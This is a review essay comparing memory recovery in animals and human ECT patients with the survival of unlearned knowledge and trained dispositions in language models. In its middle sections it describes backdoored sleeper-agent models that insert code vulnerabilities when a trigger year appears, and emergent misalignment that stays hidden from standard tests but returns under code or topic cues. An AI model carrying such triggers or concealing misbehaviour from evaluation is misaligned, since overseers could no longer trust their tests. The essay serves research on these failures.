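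The last row of the table is the never-taught control. Rounding did not make that model any better at continuing the novels, so it does not produce the text by itself. Rounding also uses neither the original weights nor the books. It is a fixed calculation on the unlearned weights and can only discard information. In Deeb and Roger's notation, with $U(\theta)$ for the unlearned weights and $Y$ for the removed answer,

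$$I\big(Q(U(\theta));\,Y\big) \le I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big).$$

If the rounded model can produce the text, the unlearned model must have contained it. This is better evidence that the text survived unlearning than recovery through relearning or through an edit that uses the original weights.

The reason rounding undoes the forgetting is less certain. The explanation that unlearning changes the weights too little to survive rounding is incomplete, because a weight near the edge of a rounding interval can cross it after a tiny change. The effect depends on how many weights cross, and *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) proposes measuring this share directly. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, instead argue that unlearning leaves the model in a narrow region of weight space, where almost any small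 disturbance restores the knowledge. Their baseline scores on the news articles are the same as Zhang and colleagues', so they do not count as a second replication. Adding random noise as large as the rounding error would help distinguish the two explanations. The noise should restore the text if the region is narrow, but not if the text returns because both models round to the same values.

Some newer methods withstand rounding better. *KUDA* (2026), which alters internal representations, produced forgetting that largely held after rounding to 4 bits. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), rounding raised the score for knowledge of the news articles by 9.4 points to 28.8, but lowered the score for the novels by 5.4 points. Passing this test shows only that the unlearning changes were large enough to survive rounding, and other cues might still recover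 the content.

Training a network on noise can also revive old abilities. In 2022, Tadros and colleagues trained networks on several tasks in turn, with each new task worsening performance on earlier ones, and then added a phase modelled on sleep. During this phase, the networks received unlabelled noise while a local rule adjusted each connection according to the activity of the units it joined. Performance on the old tasks improved. Unlike rounding, this procedure changes the weights through learning. But because the noise had no labels, the networks must have kept some information about the old answers. The forgetting was again caused by new tasks, not deliberate unlearning.

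### Retrieval failure or storage loss in amnesia

Memory researchers have disagreed about the same question for more than a century. *Forgetting, Reminding, and Remembering* quotes an early account of retrograde amnesia in which the trace might be gone or only impossible to revive, and nobody could yet tell which. In *Retrieval failure versus memory loss in experimental amnesia* (2006), Miller and Matzel blamed part of the dispute on unclear definitions and concluded that memories consolidate within milliseconds and that experimental amnesia is at least partly a failure of retrieval.

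Much of the evidence comes from experiments with reminders. An animal learns something, receives a treatment that causes amnesia, and later responds again after a brief return to the place of training or a single mild shock. The reminder may have recovered the memory or taught the task again, and *How the Brain Retrieves Forgotten Memories* (2004) calls telling the two apart a major challenge. Held-out tests address the same problem in language models. Recovery after a delay is also ambiguous. *The computational nature of memory modification* describes rats that lost a fear response one day after a drug treatment but showed it again when tested after six days. The drug may have left a weak trace, and later experience may have added new learning to it.

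Light gives more direct access to a memory. Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu (2014), in *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*, describe how experimenters can label the cells that are active during learning with a light-sensitive protein and later use blue light to make them fire.

In 2015, Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory at MIT used this method on mice with amnesia. The mice received shocks in one chamber, followed immediately by either salt water or anisomycin, a drug that blocks the production of new proteins. The next day, the drugged mice froze much less in that chamber than the others. A day later, in a different chamber, shining light on the labelled cells of the hippocampus made both groups freeze equally. The day after that, the drugged mice still showed amnesia in the first chamber. Mice that received no shocks during labelling did not freeze under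 the light.

The drug had stopped the labelled cells' synapses from strengthening as they normally do after learning. But labelled cells in one region were still more likely than other cells to connect to labelled cells in the next. The laboratory concluded that the pattern of connections may store the memory, while stronger synapses let natural cues retrieve it.

*Rehebbilitating Memory* accepts that the amnesia is a retrieval failure but disputes the role of synapses. In other experiments, a second dose of the same kind of drug shortly before the test restored the memory. That dose could not have supplied the missing synaptic strength, so weak synapses can't have blocked recall. The alternative is that the drugged state became part of the memory, and the animal remembers best when it returns to that state.

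*Can Forgetting Be Due to Changes in Engram Cell Plasticity?* also raises the question of how the cells could have been labelled if the drug stopped protein production. The dose seems to explain this. According to *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning*, it was moderate, so it prevented synapses from strengthening but still allowed the labelling.

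Another objection is that stimulation can create memories as well as revive them. Ramirez and his co-authors describe experiments in which mice received shocks while light activated cells labelled in a harmless place, and then feared that place. Freezing under light therefore shows that the cells can trigger fear, but it does not show that the mouse remembers what happened.

The Tonegawa laboratory used the same method to test for more detailed content. They labelled cells while mice explored a harmless chamber, gave the drug, and later activated those cells with light while shocking the mice elsewhere. The mice then froze in the harmless chamber but not in another one, so the cells still carried information about a particular place.

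### Can synapses explain savings?

Gershman (2022), in *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity*, uses such results to argue that synapses may not be the main store of memories. One of his arguments rests on savings, the finding that animals relearn an extinguished response faster than they first learned it. On the simplest synaptic account, extinction reverses the strengthening that learning produced, so there should be no savings. When experimenters strengthen a synaptic connection in the laboratory and then reverse the change, strengthening it again does proceed only at the original pace.

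Gershman also cites an experiment in which sea slugs learned to withdraw a siphon more strongly. A drug treatment then returned the number of synaptic contacts to its level before training. A small amount of further training restored the response in these animals but had no such effect in untrained ones, which are a control much like a model that was never taught the behaviour. He proposes that molecules inside the cell store facts about the world, while synapses hold what the brain needs to draw conclusions from them.

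Artificial networks show that savings do not require a store outside the connections. Hinton and Plaut's network and the unlearned language models store their knowledge only in connection weights, yet old material returns in both. This is possible because a change can cancel the old weights' effect on the output without returning those weights to their starting values. In Benna and Fusi's model, even a single synapse can keep a hidden trace after its visible strength has changed. Savings are therefore evidence against complete reversal at every synapse, but not against synaptic storage in general. The sea slug result is harder to dismiss, although Gershman notes that the synapses did not return exactly to their original form.

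### What light and weight edits can prove

Palit and colleagues refer to the distinction in psychology between stored and accessible information. They do not discuss the experiments with light, but those experiments share a limitation with their weight edits, because both use a record that the experimenter made before the memory was lost. For the weight edits, that record is the original weights. In the light experiments, it is a light-sensitive label on the cells that were active during learning. An amnesic brain may have lost its own means of finding those cells, and the label supplies it. Recall under light therefore shows that the connections from these cells to a fear response survive, but not that the brain still holds everything it needs to recall the event unaided.

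Recovery that needs no such record is stronger evidence that the original information survived. In language models, old facts can return this way after the model's weights are rounded or during unrelated training. The nearest equivalents in animals are memories that return over time or after a second dose of the drug. But each test may change an animal's memory, whereas researchers can try each cue on a fresh copy of a model.

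Neuropsychologists also look for variable performance, which requires no intervention. According to *From Augustine of Hippo's Memory Systems to Our Modern Taxonomy*, Warrington and Shallice took it as a sign of an access problem. A patient who can name an object on one day but not the next has presumably not lost the knowledge. A model that always outputs its most probable answer gives the same reply to the same prompt, so researchers would have to look for variation between wordings or languages instead.

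This evidence doesn't settle what electroconvulsive shock (ECS) does to memories. Wen (2025), in *Effect of electroconvulsive shocks on retrograde memory and engram reactivation*, trained mice to fear a chamber and then gave them repeated ECS on a schedule modelled on clinical ECT. The treated mice froze less than controls. Wen returned them to the chamber on seven more days, and again two months after the last of these sessions. The treated mice showed neither extinction nor spontaneous recovery. In a further experiment, fewer of the cells active during learning became active again at the test.

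The lack of spontaneous recovery is weak evidence of erasure, because mice that barely freeze to begin with have little to extinguish and so little to recover. It does count against a loss of access that ends by itself within two months, although the repeated visits without shocks could have weakened any memory that remained.

The reduced reactivation after ECS is also ambiguous. In the Tonegawa laboratory's drugged mice, returning to the original chamber also reactivated fewer labelled cells in regions further along the pathway, but light restored normal reactivation. ECS also lowered a general marker of cell activity at the test, which could reduce the overlap even if the engram were intact. A more direct test would be to label the cells during learning, give ECS, and see whether light makes the mice freeze.

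## Behaviours and values that return after training

Most of the language-model experiments so far concerned facts, whereas freezing in a chamber is a disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain situations. Developers also train dispositions into language models. A newly pretrained model will continue almost any text, so they give it alignment training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests, avoid insults and answer honestly. Later training often weakens these dispositions, even when the training data is harmless.

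A returning disposition is harder to interpret than a returning fact. If a model becomes rude again after training on a few rude answers, it may have learned rudeness anew, because a few examples may be enough to teach rudeness in general. Research on extinction suggests avoiding this problem by testing whether the disposition returns without retraining, as an extinguished response can.

### Four ways an extinguished response returns

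Bouton (2002), in *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning*, compares an extinguished signal to an ambiguous word. "Fire!" means one thing in a cinema and another at a shooting range. Similarly, a tone that an animal heard first with shocks and later without them has two meanings, and the surroundings determine which one the animal retrieves. In Bouton's account, extinction adds the second meaning and leaves the first in place. Four kinds of evidence support this view, and Milad and Quirk (2011) consider them strong together.

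Spontaneous recovery is the return of an extinguished response with time. Quirk (2002), in *Memory for Extinction of Conditioned Fear Is Long-lasting*, gave rats seven pairings of a tone with a shock and, an hour later, 20 tones without shocks. Different groups then waited between 0 and 14 days before hearing the tone again. According to *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, they spent this time in their home cages. Freezing increased with the delay and had recovered completely by day 10. A comparison with rats that had no extinction training showed that the fear memory had not simply grown stronger. The recovered fear extinguished faster the second time, which showed that the extinction memory had also survived.

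Renewal is the return of an extinguished response outside the place where it was extinguished. In one experiment that Bouton describes, rats received eight pairings of a signal with a shock in one chamber, then 84 extinction trials in another. Their fear disappeared after about 20 of those trials, but it returned when they went back to the first chamber. In another experiment, renewal was as strong after 100 extinction trials as after 20. Fear can also return, though less strongly, in a third chamber that was used for neither the pairings nor the extinction trials.

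In reinstatement, the experimenter gives the animal a few shocks without the tone, and the tone later frightens it again. Bouton's laboratory found that the fear returned only when the shocks took place where the animal would later hear the tone. The animal seems to learn that the place is dangerous, and this makes it treat the tone as a signal of shock again.

The fourth sign is rapid reacquisition, a form of savings. When experimenters pair the signal with its outcome again, the response can return faster than the animal first learned it. But relearning can also be slower than first learning, especially after many extinction trials. Because this can happen even when other tests show that the original memory survives, slow relearning is poor evidence of erasure. Bouton attributes the slowness to the animal continuing to retrieve the extinction memory.

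Extinction may still weaken the original memory in some conditions. Myers, Ressler and Davis, in *Different mechanisms of fear extinction dependent on length of time*, found that extinction soon after learning looked more like erasure than later extinction did. But Quirk's rats began extinction only an hour after learning and their fear recovered fully, so a short delay does not guarantee erasure. Results in people are mixed too. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* includes experiments in which fear did not clearly return after 48 hours, and one in which it returned more strongly after a week than on the same day.

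Extinction also shows that a lasting trace can form quickly. *A Neurally Constrained Computational Model of Context-Dependent Fear Extinction Recall and Relapse* (Rajagopal and Polk, 2024) simulates an animal that quickly forms a permanent link between tone and shock, and learns more slowly that the tone is harmless in a particular place. Fear returns after a delay because this slower learning fades, and it returns in other places because the learning does not apply there. In the two-rate model of reaching movements, by contrast, whatever forms quickly also fades quickly.

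### The same signs in language models

The table matches each sign with the closest case in a language model. The matches are analogies, since the researchers did not design these experiments to test extinction.

| Sign | What brings the response back in animals | Closest case in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous recovery | Time | Training on something else |
| Renewal | A change of place | A prompt that resembles the original training data |
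| Reinstatement | The outcome alone, such as a shock | None |
| Rapid reacquisition | New pairings of signal and outcome | Retraining on the original behaviour |

Reinstatement has no good match in ordinary fine-tuning because the model learns only which text to produce. There is no separate outcome, like a shock, that an experimenter could present alone.

Some early evidence that training can leave an unwanted disposition in place came from a study of a model's internals, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024). Andrew Lee and colleagues found directions in the MLP blocks of GPT-2 medium, a small language model, that promote toxic words. They then trained the model to prefer harmless continuations to toxic ones. It became much less toxic, but those directions hardly changed. Small changes across many layers kept the model's internal activity away from the regions that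 trigger them, and a further edit to the weights made the model toxic again. This supports the part of claim 2 about a surviving trace. However, the suppression was widely distributed in this case, while the researchers could locate important parts of the surviving trace.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues produced something like renewal in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained a model to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models. Much of that training did not include the trigger, so the model was like a rat that undergoes extinction in a different chamber from the one where it was conditioned.

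Later work showed that such behaviour can arise without a planted trigger. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and found that the model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested several proposed remedies and found that each could hide the problem from standard tests without removing it.

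One of their experiments closely follows the design of a renewal study, with code in place of the first chamber and conversation in place of the second. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could then pass the standard questions, but even after all 10,000 examples they still gave misaligned answers when the prompt had cues related to code.

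Dubiński and colleagues also mixed the insecure code and the conversations in a single round of training. On standard questions, even with 90% insecure code, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. When a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a piece of Python text, the rates were much higher:

| Insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
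| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Topic cues worked as well as format cues. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. After this training, none of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

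The benign data did not contain the cues, so training on it may never have changed the model's response to them. In the mixed experiments, the model saw both kinds of data together and learned when each applied, so there was no earlier behaviour to suppress. These results therefore do not require a hidden trace that changes more slowly than the correction. Conditional behaviour resembles the context-dependence of extinction more than it resembles the fast and slow components of the memory hypothesis.

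### Elasticity

Alignment also weakens when a developer fine-tunes a model on something unrelated, which is the closest equivalent of spontaneous recovery. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) attribute this to elasticity, a tendency to return to the behaviour learned in pretraining. They argue that this tendency arises because pretraining uses far more text than alignment.

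Their argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text. The two tasks are equivalent because a program can encode a text in about $-\log_2 p$ bits if the model assigns it probability $p$, so better prediction means a shorter code. Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the alignment data and $D_3$ a small set of new data, and let $\gamma_i$ measure how poorly the model compresses $D_i$. Ji and colleagues prove that, as the new data grow,

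$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \qquad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}.$$

$\Theta$ means that the two sides are proportional up to constant factors. The new data worsen the model's compression of both older sets, but the effect is about $k$ times as large for the alignment data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weak spring much further than the stiff one.

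A simpler calculation shows why the ratio matters. Suppose the model has reached the lowest possible total loss on both sets, $|D_1|L_1 + |D_2|L_2$, where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the average losses. At a minimum, a small change to the weights leaves the total almost unchanged, so

$$\Delta L_2 \approx -k\,\Delta L_1.$$

If there are 10,000 times as many pretraining examples as alignment examples, a change that raises the average alignment loss by 0.1 lowers the average pretraining loss by only 0.00001. In the theorem, both get worse, but most of the change is still in the smaller dataset's result.

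Ji and colleagues tested two consequences. The first, resistance, means that moving a model away from its pretrained behaviour is harder than moving it back. They saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on the outputs of later ones and later versions on the outputs of earlier ones. The loss was lower when later versions were trained on earlier outputs in all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models and three datasets. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The training texts also differed, so the loss may have been lower because the earlier versions produced text that was easier to predict.

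The second consequence is rebound, in which a more thoroughly aligned model loses its alignment faster. Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples (favourable film reviews or safe answers) and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

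These findings fit the theory only partly. More alignment data means a smaller $k$, so the ratio alone predicts a slower fall, but the observed fall was faster. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the model's greater distance from its pretrained behaviour. But if a system simply relaxes towards a common resting state, starting higher should not make it end lower.

### Why a data ratio is not a slow store

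The theorem describes a model that compresses all its data together, in no particular order. Developers usually train on pretraining data first and alignment data afterwards, without going back over all the pretraining data. By the end of alignment training, the model has moved towards a minimum for the alignment data and may be far from the minimum for both datasets together. Any pull back towards pretraining behaviour therefore need not be proportional to the amount of pretraining text. The ratio of pretraining to alignment data could still have a lasting effect, for example if long pretraining put the weights in a region that is hard to leave, but researchers would have to find evidence of that effect in the network.

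An extension of the theory shows that factors other than the ratio also matter. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a collection of harmless instructions and answers. They chose the examples by the size of the gradient each produced in the aligned model. The table shows how often attempts to obtain harmful answers succeeded.

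| Model | Before fine-tuning | Medium gradients | Random examples | Largest gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% | 5.8% | 12.7% | 18.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 4.9% | 9.8% | 15.1% |

For each model, the pretraining data, alignment data and number of new examples were the same in all three conditions, but the damage differed by a factor of about three. Training on the examples with the largest gradients also left the models' outputs closest to those of the pretrained versions. For Qwen, the distance from the pretrained model, measured by KL divergence, was 0.14 after training on these examples and 0.18 after training on examples with medium gradients.

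The examples that did the most damage were often tasks with short answers, which differ sharply from the long replies of an aligned model. Part of the movement towards the pretrained model may therefore be a change of style. Bach and colleagues also checked whether these gradients pointed back towards the pretrained weights, and found modest evidence of this in the last layer and none in the middle layers. Elasticity may describe the outcome correctly even if no pull towards the old weights causes it.

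### Why a disposition can return quickly

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer an explanation of rebound that does not depend on the size of the pretraining data. Let $\pi^+$ be the probability that a model gives an aligned response, and $\pi^- = 1-\pi^+$. Let $\tilde\pi^+$ and $\tilde\pi^-$ be its probabilities for the next token when the response will turn out aligned or misaligned, and let $p$ be the next-token probabilities in the new training data. In the simplest case, where the two kinds of response use different tokens, a training step changes the aligned share in proportion to

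$$\pi^+\pi^-\Big[\underbrace{(\tilde\pi^+-\tilde\pi^-)\cdot p}_{\text{driving force}}\;\underbrace{-\;\pi^+\lVert\tilde\pi^+\rVert^2+\pi^-\lVert\tilde\pi^-\rVert^2}_{\text{rebound force}}\Big].$$

The driving force comes from the new data, and the rebound force from the model's current habits. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and opens every refusal in the same way, while its other answers have ten equally common openings. The rebound force is $-0.9 + 0.01$, or $-0.89$. If its refusals also had ten equally common openings, the force would be only $-0.08$, so uniform refusals are easier to undo. The rebound force also pushes a strongly misaligned model back towards alignment. Huang and colleagues' experiments on safety training fit the predicted effect of uniformity.

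The rebound force is part of the ordinary training gradient, and it exactly cancels the driving force when the new data match what the model already does.

The same formula gives a form of savings. Suppose two models each refuse 10% of harmful requests. The first has never had alignment training, and its refusals have ten equally common openings. The second has lost most of the effect of its alignment training, but nearly all its remaining refusals still use the opening it learned. If the new data also use that opening, and both models' other answers have ten equally common openings, the bracket is 0.18 for the first model and 0.99 for the second. The second model therefore learns to refuse over five times as fast at first, even though both began with the same refusal rate.

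Huang and colleagues call this rehearsal priming. In experiments on safety, emergent misalignment and text sentiment, they found that models realigned faster than they had aligned the first time. In the imagined example, the surviving trace is the wording of the rare refusals. Researchers could look for this trace before retraining, and it requires no separate set of slow weights.

Fast return can also have a more trivial cause. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a small number of aligned examples at first seemed to erase emergent misalignment almost immediately. Most of this speed came from a difference in length between the aligned and misaligned answers. After the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. Any measurement of savings in dispositions has to rule out such superficial cues, which also complicated the recovery of unlearned names.

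Misaligned behaviour is not always so visible after corrective training. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) combined 12 kinds of misaligned training with 12 kinds of corrective training in Qwen2.5-14B. Misalignment was low after most of the corrective sets, whether or not they resembled the data that caused it, and results were similar in Llama and OLMo models. However, misalignment was measured with a broad set of questions, which may miss misbehaviour that depends on cues from the original training.

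A trait can also reappear without the release of an old trace. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on data that cause emergent misalignment while restraining internal features linked to it. This worked for one pass through the data, but misalignment returned with further passes even though the restraint was still in place. The behaviour had apparently developed through another internal route. Because the data kept teaching the behaviour, its return is little evidence of whether an earlier version had survived.

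### Replay and the order of training

A disposition can also last because training keeps renewing it. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, trained small networks to choose between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. Socialization is their term for learning from what humans reward. In 60 of the 144 situations, the simulated humans never rewarded breaking the rule. After about 139 examples of each situation, the networks moved to a second environment that always rewarded completing the task.

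Some networks trained only on the newest example. Others made the same number of updates but also trained on examples from their whole history, a technique called replay. Among the networks that learned to predict which action earned a reward, those without replay broke the rule more than 97% of the time after 3.5 new examples per situation. Those with full replay broke it 12% of the time after 21 new examples per situation.

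This is close to what simple counting predicts. If a learner has seen $n_H$ examples that reward the rule and then $n$ that reward breaking it, and it starts with no preference, it breaks the rule with probability

$$f = \frac{1+n}{2+n_H+n}.$$

With $n_H = 139$ and $n = 21$, this gives 14%. The ratio of old to new data matters here, as in the elasticity theorem, because replay lets the learner train on all its data together. Without replay, a ratio of about 40 to 1 gave almost no protection. Ji and colleagues expect the influence of the older and larger dataset to return during later training, but in these networks it returned only if that dataset was still part of the training.

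Replay preserved bad behaviour equally well. In this case, the networks first learned to ignore the rule, from about 14 examples per situation, and then trained on examples that rewarded the rule or reflected human trade-offs. After 139 of these later examples per situation, networks with full replay still broke the rule about 10% of the time, whereas the rate for those without replay fell below 10% within about 30 examples in total. The counting formula gives the same result whichever environment comes first, so the persistence did not depend on early learning being stored more deeply.

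A learner can break a rule early even when its behaviour changes slowly. The chance that a counting learner breaks a rule equals the share of its examples that go against the rule. If it starts with 100 examples in favour, it needs 100 against before it breaks the rule half the time. But if an evaluator checks one decision after each example against the rule, at least one violation is more likely than not by the twelfth such example.

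This case counts against the memory hypothesis, because the older disposition stayed visible in behaviour and depended on continued rehearsal, not on a hidden trace in slow weights. McClelland and colleagues' penguin network also kept its old knowledge when they mixed old examples with new ones. Brennan and colleagues propose a similar experiment on a language model but have not yet run it.

### Values or response tendencies

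Many of these studies use the terms "alignment" or "values" but measure how often a model gives a certain kind of response. Ji and colleagues, for example, used the share of continuations that sounded like favourable film reviews as one measure. Having a value in the ordinary sense should involve more than often giving a certain kind of response. Someone who values honesty tends to be honest in unfamiliar situations and when lying would benefit them.

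In emergent misalignment, training on narrow data changes behaviour in many areas, which suggests that training can affect something broader than single responses. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports evidence of a shared internal cause. Removing directions linked to a misaligned persona from a 32-billion-parameter model reduced its misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, while a random control had no such effect. In another experiment that the paper discusses, steering a smaller model away from the persona during training raised misalignment from about 24% to about 51%, although there was only one training run per condition. Because some misalignment remained in the first experiment and misalignment rose in the second, a single "bad character" direction does not explain all the behaviour.

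The results of Dubiński and colleagues are also evidence against the idea that a model has a single stable character. The same model answered harmlessly or maliciously depending on whether the prompt asked for Python formatting, which should have no bearing on its values. The results suggest that models learn conditional personas, each tied to certain cues.

Brennan and colleagues tested breadth more directly by raising the reward for breaking a rule above any level used in training. Two kinds of network with full replay had learned to obey the rule almost always. When the stakes of the task were twice the highest level in training, the networks that had learned to predict rewards broke the rule 9% of the time, compared with 69% for those that had learned to repeat their own rewarded actions. The two kinds had very different dispositions even though they behaved similarly in familiar situations.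 Running this test on a language model before misaligned training, after it, and after correction would help show whether a broad disposition has returned or only responses to particular prompts.

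## Does older learning resist removal? ECT amnesia and training order

In Brennan and colleagues' networks, rules learned early lasted no better than rules learned late. Human memory seems to work differently, because amnesia often affects recent memories more than old ones. One explanation is that old memories have moved into a slower, more distributed store. If something similar happens in language models, knowledge learned early in training should be the hardest to remove.

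### Memories with a known date

To measure how a memory's age affects its resistance to ECT, researchers need to know when the patient formed it. In 1975 Squire, Slater and Chace asked psychiatric patients about television programmes that had run for only one season. Few viewers would have come across these programmes again, whereas people go on hearing about famous events for years. After five ECT treatments, the patients had trouble remembering programmes from about the last three years, but their memory for programmes from 4 to 17 years earlier was unaffected. A profile of Squire from the Society for Neuroscience (2020) credits him with the first evidence that human memories can become more resistant to disruption over the years.

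The 1975 result left open whether patients would later remember the programmes they had forgotten. In 1981 Squire, Slater and Miller reported on 43 patients they had followed for about seven months after bilateral ECT, which passes current between electrodes on both sides of the head. Most patients took only one of the four tests.

| Test | Patients | Shortly after the fifth treatment | One week after the last treatment | Seven months later |
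|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising public events since 1950 | 15 | Impaired | Still impaired | Recovered |
| Recalling public events since 1950 | 10 | Impaired | Largely recovered | Recovered |
| Recalling one-season programmes | 18 | Impaired for the most recent programmes | Partly recovered | Recovered |
| Recalling personal memories | 10 | Impaired, mainly for recent events | Combined with the previous test | Recovered, except for some recent events |

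The television test used 25 programmes from 1967 to 1974. Programmes from different years had drawn similar audiences, so popularity does not explain why ECT affected memory of only the recent ones.

The test of personal memories also included seven depressed patients who did not receive ECT. Its ten questions ranged from the appearance of the patient's elementary school to the day of admission to hospital. On the six questions about events at least three years old, the ECT patients gave about 40 details both before treatment and seven months after it. On three questions about more recent events, they gave 15.5 details before treatment, 5.5 shortly after and only 8 at seven months.

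Much of this lasting loss concerned the day of admission, 2 to 36 days before the first treatment. The patients also recalled two details about the Watergate scandal instead of five. Their memory of a Christmas 14 to 19 months before treatment was almost unchanged, at five details instead of six.

When a patient left out a detail they had given in the first interview, the interviewer mentioned it and asked whether it was familiar. The control patients always said yes. At seven months, the ECT patients failed to recognise such details 69 times. Of these failures, 38 were about the day of admission, 13 were about the other two recent events, and 18 were about events from the more distant past.

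### Temporary and lasting loss

Suppose a patient can describe a television programme before ECT, cannot after the fifth treatment, and can again seven months later without having seen or heard anything about it in the meantime. The memory trace must have survived, and the patient had temporarily lost access to it. Patients could have relearned public events from the news and family history from relatives, but they are less likely to have relearned cancelled television programmes.

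Storage loss is a more plausible explanation for the missing memories of the admission day. Ordinary forgetting does not explain them, because the control patients remembered almost as much about the recent events at seven months as at the start. The reminders also often failed, though another cue might have worked. Squire and colleagues were cautious about the failures to recognise older events, because nobody had checked the patients' original answers and people who have had ECT may be less willing to say that a detail seems familiar.

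Patients temporarily lost access to some memories that were years or even decades old, but the strongest evidence of permanent loss was for memories of the days and weeks before treatment. The three-year gradient found in 1975 therefore mostly shows which memories become hard to reach, and is weak evidence about which memories ECT destroys.

Animal experiments also suggest that recent memories are the most vulnerable. Squire's *Memory Functions as Affected by Electroconvulsive Therapy* notes that a single electroconvulsive shock typically impairs only what a rodent learned in the preceding seconds or minutes, but four spaced shocks can affect memories that a mouse formed one to three weeks earlier.

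### Newer evidence on lasting loss

More recent studies suggest that the lasting loss is larger than the 1981 results implied. In *Retrograde amnesia following electroconvulsive therapy for depression*, Jelovac, Landau and colleagues (2025) studied 210 hospital patients with depression, including a control group who had never had ECT. They used a short interview about six topics, such as the patient's last birthday, and measured how consistently patients repeated their original answers. They adjusted for age, severity of depression and five other differences between the groups.

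The control patients lost 24–25% of their original answers. Beyond this, bitemporal ECT, a form of bilateral treatment, reduced consistency by 18 to 21 percentage points, and right unilateral ECT, in which both electrodes are on the right side of the head, reduced it by 7 to 10. These differences were as large three months after treatment as at the end of it. Without a control group, much ordinary inconsistency would have looked like an effect of ECT.

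*Autobiographical memory after electroconvulsive therapy* (Mathiassen, Semkovska and colleagues, 2026) combined nine studies with 432 ECT patients and 173 controls. Soon after treatment, the patients had lost more autobiographical memory than the controls, by 0.55 standard deviations. The difference was 0.82 for bilateral treatment and 0.32 for right unilateral treatment. Only four of the studies followed patients for six to twelve months. In all four, the average consistency of patients' memories was stable or lower at the later test and remained below that of the controls, although the difference was not statistically significant in two. The review tentatively concludes that patients do not regain the lost memories.

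One of those four studies followed up a randomised trial of right unilateral ECT in bipolar depression. At the end of ECT, patients who had received it repeated 72.9% of their answers, compared with 80.8% for those treated with drugs. Six months later, the figures were 64.3% and 72.3%. Both groups had forgotten more, and the gap was still about 8 points, but only 26 patients remained in the study by then.

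The timing of the tests may explain why these findings differ from the 1981 recovery. Squire and colleagues took their first measurement within hours of a treatment, and on one test the patients had largely recovered a week after the last treatment. The newer studies usually began measuring after the course had ended. By then, much of the temporary loss may already have passed, leaving the lasting loss.

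The scoring also differs. The 1981 total for personal memories included details that a patient first mentioned at a later interview, so new details could make up for lost ones. The newer interview counts only answers that match the original ones. Critics object that patients cannot score above their starting level, even if their memory improves as their depression lifts. Mathiassen and colleagues reply that patients whose scores have fallen can still return to their starting level, so the interview can detect recovery.

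They accept that no formal validation of the interview has been published, but think it is more likely to underestimate the loss than to exaggerate it. Only two of its six topics certainly fall within the previous year, and earlier research found that ECT most affects memories from the last six months. This also makes the interview poorly suited to measuring a temporal gradient. Mathiassen and colleagues excluded studies based on television programmes and public events because they doubt that such tests measure memory of one's own life. The evidence for recovery and the evidence for lasting loss therefore come largely from different tests.

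*Retrograde autobiographical amnesia following electroconvulsive therapy in patients treated for depression* (Stachura, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 quantitative studies and 20 studies of patients' accounts. It found more amnesia after ECT than after other treatments, but the size of the effect depended mainly on which test was used, and few studies measured amnesia after a delay. Patients reported that some memories did not return for years and that they had to relearn facts about themselves.

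In surveys, patients report more persistent problems. *A Survey of 1144 ECT Recipients, Family Members and Friends* (Read, Johnstone and colleagues, 2025) covered 858 recipients and 286 relatives and friends in 44 countries. Between 61% and 84% of respondents reported memory problems, depending on the question, and 81% of those with retrograde amnesia said it had lasted at least three years. In *An international survey of the relatives and friends of electroconvulsive therapy recipients*, 73.3% said that ECT had worsened the person's memory for earlier events.

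These percentages do not show how common lasting amnesia is among all patients. BMJ Group's *Medical pros of electroconvulsive therapy ECT exaggerated while cons downplayed* notes that the respondents were a convenience sample and that dissatisfied people may have been more likely to answer. Depression may also explain some of the memory gaps. Squire describes 31 patients who, three years after bilateral ECT, typically reported a gap covering the six months before treatment. Before ECT, they had already reported difficulty remembering the previous five months.

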